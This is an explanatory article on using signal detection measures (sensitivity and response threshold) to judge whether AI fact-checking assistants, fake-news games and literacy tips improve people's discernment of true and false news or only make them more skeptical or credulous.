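# Do AI assistants help users tell true from false, or only make them more or less believing?

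## Better judgment and a changed readiness to believe: how to tell them apart

AI assistants, or chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok (the assistant on the social network X), are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them for many things, including checking whether a claim is true. On X, a user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok's public answer appears underneath, usually within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026), a paper about these exchanges, cites a count of 1,555,275 fact-checking requests in English to Grok and the AI search service Perplexity between February and September 2025. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people get news from a chatbot each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that about a third of those users ask the chatbot how reliable a news source is.

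An exchange with an AI assistant often changes what a user believes. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what happened to the user's other beliefs. The user may have become more skeptical, and now doubt true claims as well as false ones. They may have become more credulous, and now accept more of both. Or they may have become better at telling true from false, so that the gap between their belief in true claims and their belief in false ones has widened. A user can also become better at telling claims apart and more skeptical at the same time.

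The assistant's accuracy doesn't show which of these has happened. *Fact-check?* also reports that, on 188 posts, Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed among themselves 59.3% of the time. By that measure, Grok did about as well as another fact-checker. But someone who reads "this is false" under post after post might learn which posts are false, or only that posts on X deserve little trust.

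### Four outcomes and two numbers

Researchers use signal detection theory to separate better judgment from a changed readiness to believe. Psychologists first used this mathematical theory to study perception, specifically how well someone can pick out a signal from background noise. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, applies it to news, treating real stories as the signal and fake ones as the noise.

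Judging a claim true or false has four possible outcomes. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) showed 634 people at Chilean universities a set of headlines, including a true one, that masks are effective against the spread of COVID-19, and a false one, that the vaccine may cause infertility. Calling the mask headline true is a hit, and calling it false is a miss. Calling the infertility headline true is a false alarm, and calling it false is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of true claims that a person judges true, and the remaining true claims are misses. The false-alarm rate F is the share of false claims that a person judges true, and the remaining false claims are correct rejections. H and F therefore determine the rates of all four outcomes.

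Behind the two rates the theory puts a simple picture of the mind. Each claim gives the reader some impression of how true it is. Impressions vary from claim to claim, but those of true claims are stronger on average, so that the two kinds form two overlapping bell curves along one scale. Somewhere on that scale the reader has a threshold, and he believes whatever lands above it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The response threshold, written c, is the place of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks; the literature also calls it the criterion or response bias. With "true" as the positive response, the formulas are:

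d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is the converted hit rate minus the converted false-alarm rate, and the threshold is the negative of their average.

Both formulas follow from the picture. If zero is midway between the peaks, true claims centre on d′/2 and false ones on −d′/2, each with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at c, the share of true claims above it, H, satisfies z(H) = d′/2 − c, and the share of false claims above it, F, satisfies z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(H) − z(F) = d′, and adding them gives z(H) + z(F) = −2c.

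A d′ of zero means that the person believes true and false claims equally often, which is chance performance. A c of zero means that they reject true claims as often as they believe false ones. A positive c means a lean towards answering "false" (skepticism, if the lean is strong), and a negative c means a lean towards "true" (credulity). Some papers reverse the sign, so a reader comparing papers has to check which convention each one uses.

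The threshold is the less intuitive of the two. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, explain it with an example from Higham's career. In Canada, where he had taught, the average undergraduate essay earned about 70%. In Britain 70% is a first-class mark, so he had to lower the average of his first batch to about 62%. His opinion of the essays had not changed, but an essay now had to be better to earn a given mark.

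Two technical points matter in small studies. The formulas assume that both curves have the same spread, though a variant of the theory covers cases where they do not. Also, z has no finite value at 0 or 1, so a person who believes every true claim and no false one would have an infinite d′. A common correction, which Puebla and colleagues used, replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of claims of that kind. With 20 true and 20 false claims, perfect judgment then scores a d′ of 3.92. With five of each, equally perfect judgment scores only 2.56.

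### An invented example: one user and three assistants

In this made-up example, a user reads a long list of claims without any help and believes 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.30) is −0.524, his d′ is 0.78, which means he has some ability to tell true claims from false ones, and his c is 0.14, which means he leans slightly towards doubt. He then goes through comparable lists with three different assistants.

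| | True claims he believes | False claims he believes | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Assistant that makes him skeptical | 42% | 16% | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Assistant that makes him discriminating | 76% | 16% | 1.70 | 0.14 |
| Assistant that makes him credulous | 78% | 50% | 0.77 | −0.39 |

(The wobble in the second decimal of d′ comes from rounding the percentages.)

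His belief in false claims falls from 30% to 16% in both the skeptical and the discriminating case, so a study that asked him only about false claims could not tell the two apart. In the skeptical case he has only raised his threshold for believing claims. Out of 100 false claims, he no longer believes 14 that he used to believe, but out of 100 true claims, he also no longer believes 18. If he meets true and false claims equally often, the share he judges correctly falls from 65% to 63% in the skeptical case and rises to 80% in the discriminating case. The skeptical case's loss is larger if more of the claims he meets are true.

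A study with only true claims would make the opposite error, ranking the assistant that made him credulous slightly above the one that improved his judgment. Higham and colleagues call the result of a study with fake news alone "entirely ambiguous" because lower ratings could come from better judgment or from stricter standards, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

People have also shown caution without discrimination in real studies. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, describe a study in which American Democrats and Republicans responded to true and false political information. Participants told the two kinds apart with considerable accuracy when asked whether the information was true. When asked whether they would share it, they applied a much higher threshold, but their sensitivity was no better than chance, meaning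 they were as willing to share false information as true.

### Discernment scores and ROC curves

Many misinformation studies report neither d′ nor c. Their usual measure is the discernment score, which is average belief in true claims minus average belief in false ones. It has the great merit of requiring both kinds of claim, and it works with rating scales as well as with yes-or-no answers. But it leaves out which way a person leans. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, illustrate this with two imaginary studies. In one, participants accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news; in the other, 80% and 50%. The discernment score is 30 points both times. The first group, however, is good at rejecting falsehoods and no better than a coin toss on true stories, and the second group is the reverse. (Their d′ is also the same, at 0.84, while c is 0.42 in the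 one and −0.42 in the other.)

Pfänder and Altay therefore add a second measure, skepticism bias, which is the average error on true news minus the average error on false news. It is +30 points for the first imaginary study and −30 for the second.

The discernment score and d′ do not always agree as closely as they do here, because a change in the user's threshold alone can change the score. In the invented example, the user's score starts at 30 points and falls to 26 when he becomes skeptical and to 28 when he becomes credulous, although his sensitivity stays the same. Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice.

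A third tool, the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, shows what a person's hit rate and false-alarm rate would be at every threshold. Researchers can draw one from ratings, without asking anyone to change their threshold. Suppose participants rate claims from 1 to 7. The researchers first count only ratings of 7 as "true" and calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate. Then they count 6 and 7, then 5 to 7, and so on down the scale. Each step gives one point on a graph with false alarms along the bottom and hits up the side. Higham and colleagues work through a model in which the two bell curves lie one standard deviation apart. Under the strictest rule, the model reader accepts 2.3% of true news and 0.1% of false news. Under the next rule the figures are 15.9% and 2.3%, then 50% and 15.9%, and both keep rising until the reader accepts everything.

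Someone who cannot tell true from false produces a straight diagonal, because loosening the rule always lets in true and false statements at the same rate. The better someone discriminates, the more the curve bows towards the top left corner and the larger the area under it. An area of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. As Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. In their survey, 19,037 people in 19 countries rated ten statements about Russia's war against Ukraine in the spring of 2022. The average area was 0.615, not far above chance, and the average c was 0.405, a clear lean towards "false".

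On such a graph, the first and third assistants only move the invented user along his original curve, one towards the corner where he believes little and the other towards the corner where he believes nearly everything. The area under the curve stays at about 0.71. Only the assistant that makes him better at telling true from false moves him to a higher curve, with an area of about 0.89.

### How people judge news without an assistant

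To judge an assistant's effect, it helps to know how well people tell true from false without one. The largest summary, by Pfänder and Altay, pooled 303 results from 67 articles. The 194,438 participants, in 40 countries, had rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. The studies had a neutral control condition, in which nobody had tried to improve or sway the participants' judgment.

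People were rather good at telling true news from false. They rated true news 1.12 standard deviations higher than false news, a large difference by the standards of psychology, and 298 of the 303 results showed a difference in that direction. They doubted true news more often than they believed false news. This lean towards doubt was much smaller, at 0.32 standard deviations, and much less consistent, appearing in 203 of the 303 results. Pfänder and Altay had only average ratings for most studies, so they could not compute d′ and c for those. For the studies whose raw data they had, the two indices led to the same main findings. In those data, about 80% of participants rated true news above false news, and 59% leaned towards doubt.

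The lean towards doubt is the less well supported of the two results. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people from 31 American experiments in a signal detection analysis. Sensitivity was again well above chance. But participants correctly judged 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones, and the overall threshold was indistinguishable from neutral, with individual studies on both sides.

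Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask. In Pfänder and Altay's data, yes-or-no questions produced less doubt than four-point scales, and headlines with a picture produced more doubt than bare text. The choice of stories also matters. Nearly all the false news in their collection came from fact-checking sites, which select stories by their own criteria. In three of the papers, researchers instead collected headlines from news outlets as they appeared and had people judge them soon afterwards. Discernment was lower in those studies, and participants leaned towards belief.

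So there is no fixed human threshold to compare chatbot users with, and sensitivity also depends on how hard the claims are. A study of AI assistance therefore needs its own comparison group, judging the same claims in the same format.

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the threshold for believing a claim can matter. In the study, 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged 80 political headlines, half of them true. On average they believed 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.52 and a threshold (c) of 0.38. To avoid circularity, Hubeny and colleagues computed each person's sensitivity and threshold from one half of the headlines and used them to predict belief in false headlines in the other half. The threshold was the stronger predictor every time, with standardised coefficients between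 −0.49 and −0.67, against −0.14 to −0.32 for sensitivity. People who believed fewer false headlines were somewhat better at telling true from false, but the larger difference was that they were less ready to believe headlines in general. An assistant that lowers belief in false claims could therefore be improving users' judgment or only making them less ready to believe, and these results make the second a serious possibility.

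### Partisan bias: one person, two thresholds

So far we have assumed that each person has a single threshold for believing a claim, but in politics most people seem to have two. In signal detection terms, partisan bias is a lower threshold for claims that suit one's own side than for claims that suit the other. This differs from the everyday idea that partisans are bad at telling true from false, because a reader can be equally good at it for both sides' claims and still need much more convincing to believe those that suit the other side.

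In the political study by Hubeny and colleagues, the thresholds for unwelcome and welcome headlines differed by 0.66 on average. Suppose a reader has a d′ of 0.78 for all headlines, but a c of 0 for those that flatter his party and 0.66 for those that flatter the other. He will believe 65% of the true and 35% of the false headlines that flatter his party, and 39% of the true and 15% of the false ones that flatter the other. He will seem gullible about the first group and closed-minded about the second, even though his sensitivity is the same for both.

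The evidence for this pattern is strong. In *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke ran four experiments with 2,423 participants and found a marked partisan bias that was unrelated to how well people told true from false overall. The bias was a better predictor of who would accept misinformation than that ability was. Pfänder and Altay found that people showed no reliable lean toward belief or disbelief on politically welcome news but were clearly skeptical of unwelcome news, a shift of 0.78 standard deviations.

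Whether politics also affects sensitivity is less certain, but any effect is small. Pfänder and Altay estimated a gain of 0.08 on welcome news, and Sultan and colleagues also found a small gain, but neither result could be distinguished from zero. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, a study of statements by politicians, did find that people were slightly better at telling true from false when a statement matched their politics. The effect on overall belief was about eight times as large.

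An AI assistant might raise a user's threshold for believing the other party's claims and lower it for their own party's, leaving the average c unchanged. A study that measured only the average would miss both changes. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng therefore recommend that a test of any remedy for misinformation include true and false claims, with some of each that fit the participant's beliefs and some that do not. In a review of this research, *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) treat the gap between the two thresholds as a separate cause of false belief, alongside sensitivity and the overall threshold. They call this gap myside bias because it is not confined to party politics.

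### With the assistant in view, and without it

Assisted sensitivity is how well a person separates true from false with the assistant's answer in view, and unassisted sensitivity is how well they do so on new claims without it. A user who copied a flawless assistant's verdicts would have perfect assisted sensitivity but might have learned nothing. Assisted and unassisted performance can also move in opposite directions. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month classifying news items as real or fake and discussing them with an AI system. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average during the assisted sessions, but their unassisted accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested 961 people immediately and again ten days later, by then without the AI fact-checking system. The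 groups that had used it made the largest immediate gains, but on claims nobody had seen before they did no better than people who had read unrelated news. Both experiments report accuracy rather than d′, so a shift in threshold could account for part of either result.

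## Fake-news games and literacy tips: gains that turned out to be skepticism

Psychologists met this problem before people began asking chatbots to check claims, when they were testing ways to protect people from fake news. The best-known of these was Bad News, a free browser game that people have played more than a million times. Early studies reported that it made players better at spotting misinformation. Two other psychologists then separated sensitivity from the response threshold in the same data and found that the players had mostly become more skeptical. A larger re-analysis, co-written by one of the game's designers, has since disputed that conclusion.

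### What players do, and what the first studies reported

In Bad News, the player plays a fake-news producer who tries to gain followers without losing all credibility. Over about 15 minutes, they earn a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. A shorter game, Go Viral!, does the same for COVID-19 misinformation with three techniques. Both games are based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist W. J. McGuire developed in the 1960s. According to the theory, exposure to a weakened form of a misleading argument helps people resist the full-strength version later, much as a vaccine helps them resist a virus.

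Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, who created the game Bad News, published its first large test in 2019. About 14,000 players rated the reliability of five news items from 1 to 7, before and after playing. Ratings of the three false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, and ratings of the two true items fell by at most 0.04. The study had no control group, so Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, randomly assigned 198 people to play either Bad News or Tetris. They reported an effect of 0.60 standard deviations on ratings of 18 false tweets and called it "clear evidence in support of the intervention". Participants had also rated three true tweets, but the researchers left those ratings out of the paper.

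### The ROC re-analysis

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed the raw data, including ratings of true items. Four papers on Bad News and one on Go Viral! met its criteria. These papers provided 13 sets of before-and-after ratings from 17,867 people. Eight sets came from people who played one of the games, and five from people who played Tetris or nothing.

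They drew an ROC curve from each participant's seven-point ratings and used the area under it to measure sensitivity. In place of c they used an index called B″D, computed from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

It runs from −1 to +1 and, like c, is positive when a person leans towards "false". They calculated it at six points of the scale and averaged the results. Neither measure requires the two bell curves to have the same spread.

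| Group | Area before | Area after | B″D before | B″D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 13,564 players from the 2019 study | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, 96 people in the 2020 trial | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Tetris, 102 people in the 2020 trial | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Bad News, 58 people followed for 13 weeks | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Tetris, 60 people followed for 13 weeks | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
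| Go Viral!, 1,771 players | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

(For the groups followed for 13 weeks, "after" is the average of four later tests.)

In the 2020 trial, people who played Bad News came to doubt true tweets as well as false ones. Their sensitivity did not measurably improve, but their threshold rose, while the Tetris players' threshold barely changed.

The 2019 study does show a small gain in sensitivity, of 0.17 standard deviations, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute to the choice of items. The two true items said that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Both were widely known, and their average rating before the game was 6.10 out of 7. The false items were invented, such as a pay dispute delaying the last season of *Game of Thrones*. Players who became more suspicious of everything could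 show it only on the false items, because they were already confident that the true ones were true, and this would look like a gain in sensitivity. The gain disappeared in the 2020 trial, where the true tweets were about as obscure as the false ones (one true tweet said that the Super Bowl's overnight ratings had hit a ten-year low).

Pooling all the sets, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that sensitivity rose by 0.17 standard deviations among players and by 0.09 in the comparison groups, a difference of 0.08 that could easily be due to chance. Skepticism, as measured by B″D, rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 in the comparison groups, a statistically significant difference. The reported test statistic for sensitivity implies a margin of error from about −0.2 to 0.4, so the data show a clear rise in skepticism but don't rule out a modest gain in sensitivity.

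It is less clear why players became more skeptical. They may have started to demand more evidence before calling anything reliable. They could have learned to do this from the test itself, since 18 of its 21 items were false in some studies, although Go Viral! had the same effect in a test with equal numbers of true and false items. Or both true and false news may have started to seem less true to them. If a game trains people to notice emotional or polarising language, they will notice it in reputable newspapers too. In signal detection terms, both bell curves would shift down the scale while the threshold stayed the same. Either change would produce the same hit and false-alarm rates, so neither B″D nor c can distinguish the two explanations.

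Later tests have been mixed even on skepticism. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, tested 282 people with a larger set of items that had circulated online, and found that Bad News changed neither sensitivity nor the threshold. Iyengar, Gupta and Priya studied 1,002 people at Indian universities and found a gain in sensitivity of 0.45 standard deviations. But their study had no control group, and everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for half of them. The average area was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and the threshold did not clearly change.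 Participants who saw the sets in the original order did not improve either, so easier headlines may not fully explain the gain that Iyengar, Gupta and Priya found. With 150 people, the experiment could have missed a gain much smaller than 0.30 standard deviations.

### Fact-checks, literacy tips and news about misinformation

More ordinary remedies can have the same side effect. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran experiments with 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Participants in the treatment groups saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. Depending on the group, these were fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, each in two versions. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.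 The American results, in scale points relative to the control group, were:

| Posts shown | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | no clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | no clear change | −0.10 |
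| News about misinformation, noting that it is limited | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| News about misinformation, without that context | −0.14 | −0.13 |

News about misinformation without context comes closest to pure skepticism, because it lowered belief in true and false claims by almost the same amount. Only the fact-checks significantly widened the gap between belief in true and false claims, and only in the United States. In Poland, both fact-checks reduced belief in false claims, but four of the six kinds of post reduced belief in true ones, and news about misinformation without context made people worse at telling true claims from false ones. In Hong Kong, no effect was statistically significant.

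These results don't fully support the paper's abstract, which describes all the interventions as reducing belief in both false and true claims. For example, the standard tips for spotting fake news had no clear effect on belief in true claims in either the United States or Poland. The test was also small, with five statements per person, and in the United States every effect had disappeared a week later. An *Author Correction* (2024) added funding from Meta, Facebook's owner, to the paper's declaration of interests.

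Hoes and colleagues argue that even a small loss of belief in true claims can outweigh the benefit, because most people meet far more reliable news than misinformation. If a scale point of harm counts the same as a scale point of benefit, then by a rough calculation from their American figures, news about misinformation with context does more harm than good once more than about two-thirds of the claims a person meets are true. The fact-check stressing who made the claim, which did improve discernment, breaks even at about three-quarters.

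### The dispute over difference scores

Results like these persuaded many researchers that a test needs true claims as well as false ones. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) compared the designs in use and recommended measuring how well people discern true from false content. Higham and colleagues agree, but object to using the discernment score, which is the difference between the average ratings of true and false claims, because it can grow when only people's thresholds have moved.

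The reason is that ROC curves are bowed. Suppose a very trusting reader has a d′ of 1 and believes 93% of true claims and 69% of false ones. If he raises his threshold to the neutral point, he will believe 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. His belief in false claims falls by 38 points and his belief in true claims by only 24, so his discernment score rises from 24 to 38 even though his d′ is still 1. If his threshold had started at the neutral point, raising it by the same amount would have lowered his score.

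A reader using a seven-point scale needs six thresholds, one between each pair of adjacent ratings, and their spacing matters too. Higham and colleagues modelled a reader whose sensitivity never changes. When the reader uses the whole scale evenly, the average ratings are 4.50 for true news and 3.50 for false, a difference of 1.00. When the reader becomes much more skeptical, the averages fall to 2.75 and 1.56 and the difference rises to 1.18. When the reader is neutral again but answers mostly with 1s and 7s, the difference is 2.18. The area under the ROC curve varies by only 0.019 across the three cases.

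They also found a real case in an experiment with 1,216 Bad News players, published by Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden in 2022. Ratings of false posts fell by more than ratings of true ones, which looked like better discernment. But the area under the curve, which measures discernment, went only from 0.82 to 0.83, a change that chance could easily explain, while B″D, which measures skepticism, rose from 0.11 to 0.25.

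The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on the size of the effect. In the model, the difference score doubled because the reader used the scale differently, which a game need not cause. A very large increase in skepticism raised the score by less than a fifth. An error of that size would barely affect a large finding, such as Pfänder and Altay's finding that people generally rate true news well above false, but it can easily produce or hide an effect as small as those reported for the games.

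### The designers' replies

The designers have answered partly by explaining what they meant to measure. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, the 2022 paper with the disputed experiment, they write that they chose their test posts for the manipulation technique each one used, not mainly for being false. A game could teach people to recognise manipulation but not falsehood. Showing that it does still requires a comparison with posts that do not manipulate, because players who see manipulation in every post have not learned to recognise it.

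The two designers have also accepted much of the criticism. In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, 2023), they and their co-authors acknowledge that the early work on Bad News included only a few real news items. They say that researchers should interpret any change in the ability to detect fake news alongside changes in general distrust and gullibility.

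The designers then worked with Johannes Leder and others to improve the game's effect by adding exercises with feedback after play. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, describes the experiments. In the ROC results that Seabrooke and colleagues list for an experiment with 2,558 people, those who only played Bad News became more skeptical, by 0.35 standard deviations, and no better at telling true from false. Those who also did the exercises became more skeptical by only 0.16 and gained 0.06 in sensitivity. Another experiment in the paper, with 882 people and no control group, showed a gain of 0.19 in sensitivity and a slight move towards belief. Seabrooke and colleagues call the gains from feedback negligible. They are small, but the exercises seem to have cut the skepticism the game added by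 about half.

The most direct reply is *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (2026), by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, including van der Linden. They analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and short inoculation videos consistently improved discrimination. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford presents this as a rebuttal of the 2023 re-analysis and quotes their conclusion that inoculation works "without inducing response bias".

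More data could explain why Simchon and colleagues detected a gain in sensitivity and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did not, since the earlier estimate did not rule one out. It does not so easily explain why the two analyses disagree about skepticism, because the earlier one found a clear rise in most of the groups that played the games. The added experiments, the inclusion of videos or the different statistical model may explain that disagreement.

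Critics have established that the early studies did not support the claims made for Bad News, and that in several of them the apparent improvement was a higher threshold for judging news true. Their criticism does not rule out that inoculation can improve sensitivity, and in the largest analysis so far it did on average. The designers' case for Bad News played on its own remains weak, because in their own experiment with 2,558 people, the players who got no feedback became more skeptical but no more discerning.

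## ChatGPT's verdicts on forty political headlines

Unlike a game or a list of tips, which gives people a general warning, a fact-check gives a verdict on one claim, so a reader can become more skeptical of that claim without doubting everything else. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested whether a chatbot's verdicts improve judgment in this way. On average, they found no improvement among 2,159 American participants.

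The experiment used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on a language model called GPT-3.5. DeVerna described that version as "now outdated" when he spoke to Dolan (2025) for *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. The experiment's findings about ChatGPT's accuracy are therefore out of date, but its findings about how people respond to right and wrong verdicts are still useful.

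### The headlines and the verdicts

All 40 headlines came from political stories that had actually circulated. The researchers took the 20 true ones from mainstream outlets such as the *New York Times* and Fox News, and the 20 false ones from the fact-checking site Snopes. Half of the headlines favoured Democrats and half Republicans. About half of the participants, the belief group, were asked whether each headline was accurate and answered yes or no. The others, the sharing group, were asked whether they would share it on social media. The researchers kept the questions apart because thinking about accuracy can change what people are willing to share.

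Each group had four conditions. Control participants saw only the headlines. In the forced condition, ChatGPT's answer appeared under every headline, and in the optional condition it appeared only if the participant clicked a button. In the fourth condition, participants saw fact-checks written by people.

The researchers pasted each headline into ChatGPT once, without the name of the outlet, and asked whether it was likely to be true. ChatGPT hedged many of its answers, so three of the researchers read all the answers and sorted them into "true", "false" and "unsure".

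| | Verdict "true" | Verdict "unsure" | Verdict "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 (15%) | 13 (65%) | 4 (20%) |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 (10%) | 18 (90%) |

GPT-3.5 got 90% of the false headlines right, but it leaned towards "false" in general. In 2024 DeVerna and colleagues gave it the headlines again and made it choose between "true" and "false". It answered "true" for 7 of the 20 true headlines and 2 of the 20 false ones. Treating the model as the judge gives a d′ of 0.90 and a c of 0.83, which means it had some ability to separate true from false and a very high threshold for answering "true". When the researchers also asked for reasons, the model got one more true headline right.

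Thirteen of the 15 headlines that ChatGPT marked "unsure" were true. The researchers suggest this is because the true headlines were more recent, and so less likely to be in the model's training data. A reader who disbelieved every headline marked "false" and believed all the others would have judged 34 of the 40 correctly, or 85%, compared with about 70% for control participants. But participants had no way of knowing that "unsure" usually meant "true".

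### Belief with and without the verdicts

DeVerna and colleagues measured the effect on belief with the discernment score. Compared with the control condition, the score was 4.5 points lower in the forced condition and 0.3 points lower in the optional one, and chance could explain both differences. The margin of error for the forced condition runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 0.9, so ChatGPT's verdicts could have done real harm there but are unlikely to have helped much. The human fact-checks raised the score by 18 points.

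A regression in the paper's supplement also lets us estimate d′ and c, because it shows roughly how often a participant of average age and education believed each kind of headline.

| Condition | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 69% | 29% | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT's answer always shown | 68% | 33% | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| ChatGPT's answer optional | 69% | 30% | 1.02 | 0.01 |
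| Human fact-check | 86% | 28% | 1.66 | −0.25 |

(Rounding in the published coefficients could shift all eight percentages up or down together by two or three points. That would change each c by less than 0.1 and would hardly affect the differences between the rows.)

So ChatGPT's answers made participants neither better at telling true from false nor more skeptical. The lack of added skepticism is more surprising, because ChatGPT judged 22 headlines false and only three true. Given the results of the fake-news games, one might have expected so many "false" verdicts to make people doubt everything a little more.

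The human fact-checks raised sensitivity by about 0.6 and moved the threshold towards belief. Nearly all of the gain came from true headlines, which participants believed about 16 points more often than the control group did. Belief in false headlines fell by only about 2 points.

By the same kind of estimate, control participants in the sharing group were only 8.5 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones. ChatGPT's answers barely changed that gap. The human fact-checks added 9 points, roughly doubling it.

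### What each verdict did

Some of ChatGPT's verdicts changed participants' beliefs, even though the average effect was near zero. DeVerna and colleagues compared the forced and control conditions separately for each combination of headline type (true or false) and verdict. They found two significant changes in belief, both for the worse. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in false headlines with an "unsure" verdict rose by 9.12 points. The first result comes from four headlines and the second from only two, so both may be partly due to the particular stories.

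It matters just as much that ChatGPT did not lower belief in the 18 false headlines it correctly labelled as false. In the regression, belief was even about 3 points higher in the forced condition, but the researchers kept that increase out of the main text because their analysis of the raw averages did not confirm it.

The result can't be explained just by participants' low initial belief in the false headlines, which left less room for a fall. When ChatGPT wrongly called true headlines false, the fall in belief was equivalent to raising the threshold for believing a headline by about 0.3 standard deviations. The same shift would have cut belief in the 18 false headlines from about 28% to 19%. Overall discernment would have risen by about 6 points, well outside the margin of error.

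The human fact-checks had the same problem. Each began with a plain statement that the claim was true or false, and those with a "false" verdict also had almost no effect.

The researchers' screening for inattentive participants may be part of the explanation. They added a headline claiming that the sky is yellow, told participants beforehand to answer "yes" to it, and excluded everyone who did not. This removed between 54% and 67% of participants in the four belief conditions. But anyone who answered "yes" to every headline would have passed. If many such people remained, their answers would have raised the measured belief in false headlines in every condition, regardless of any fact-check. The published rates are compatible with this explanation but cannot confirm it.

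Participants' general attitude to AI does not seem to have mattered much, since those who trusted AI more showed no measurable difference in how they responded to the forced verdicts.

### The human fact-checks and the optional button

The human and AI fact-checks differed in much more than their source, so the experiment cannot show that the 18-point gain came from people trusting human fact-checkers more than AI.

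The biggest difference was accuracy. The human fact-checks were right about all 40 headlines, while ChatGPT gave the right verdict on 21, the wrong one on four and no clear verdict on 15. The human checks were also more direct and covered whether the publisher was trustworthy, but ChatGPT did not have the publisher's name. Participants knew when an answer came from ChatGPT, and the survey's introduction to ChatGPT included a warning that it "may not always provide accurate information". In the human condition, participants learned only that they would see fact-checking information.

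The first draft of *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model can decrease news discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) had no group that saw human fact-checks. The researchers added one at reviewers' request and ran it between March and June 2024, a year after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned to see either human or ChatGPT fact-checks. The accuracy and clarity of the human verdicts could account for the whole gain. To test the effect of the source alone, researchers would need to show everyone the same text and change only the name attached to it.

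The results from the optional condition are even easier to misread. On average, participants in the belief group opened ChatGPT's answer for 21.6 of the 40 headlines. About half of them opened nearly all the answers, and the rest opened only a few. In the 2023 draft, DeVerna and colleagues report that belief in false headlines was 29 points higher where participants had opened the answer than where they had not, compared with a difference of only 1.5 points for true headlines. A reader could take this to mean that reading a fact-check led people to believe falsehoods.

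The researchers warn against that conclusion because participants chose when to open ChatGPT's answers. Someone who already believed a headline may have clicked to have it confirmed. People who open every answer may also differ from people who open none, for example in how readily they say "yes" to any question.

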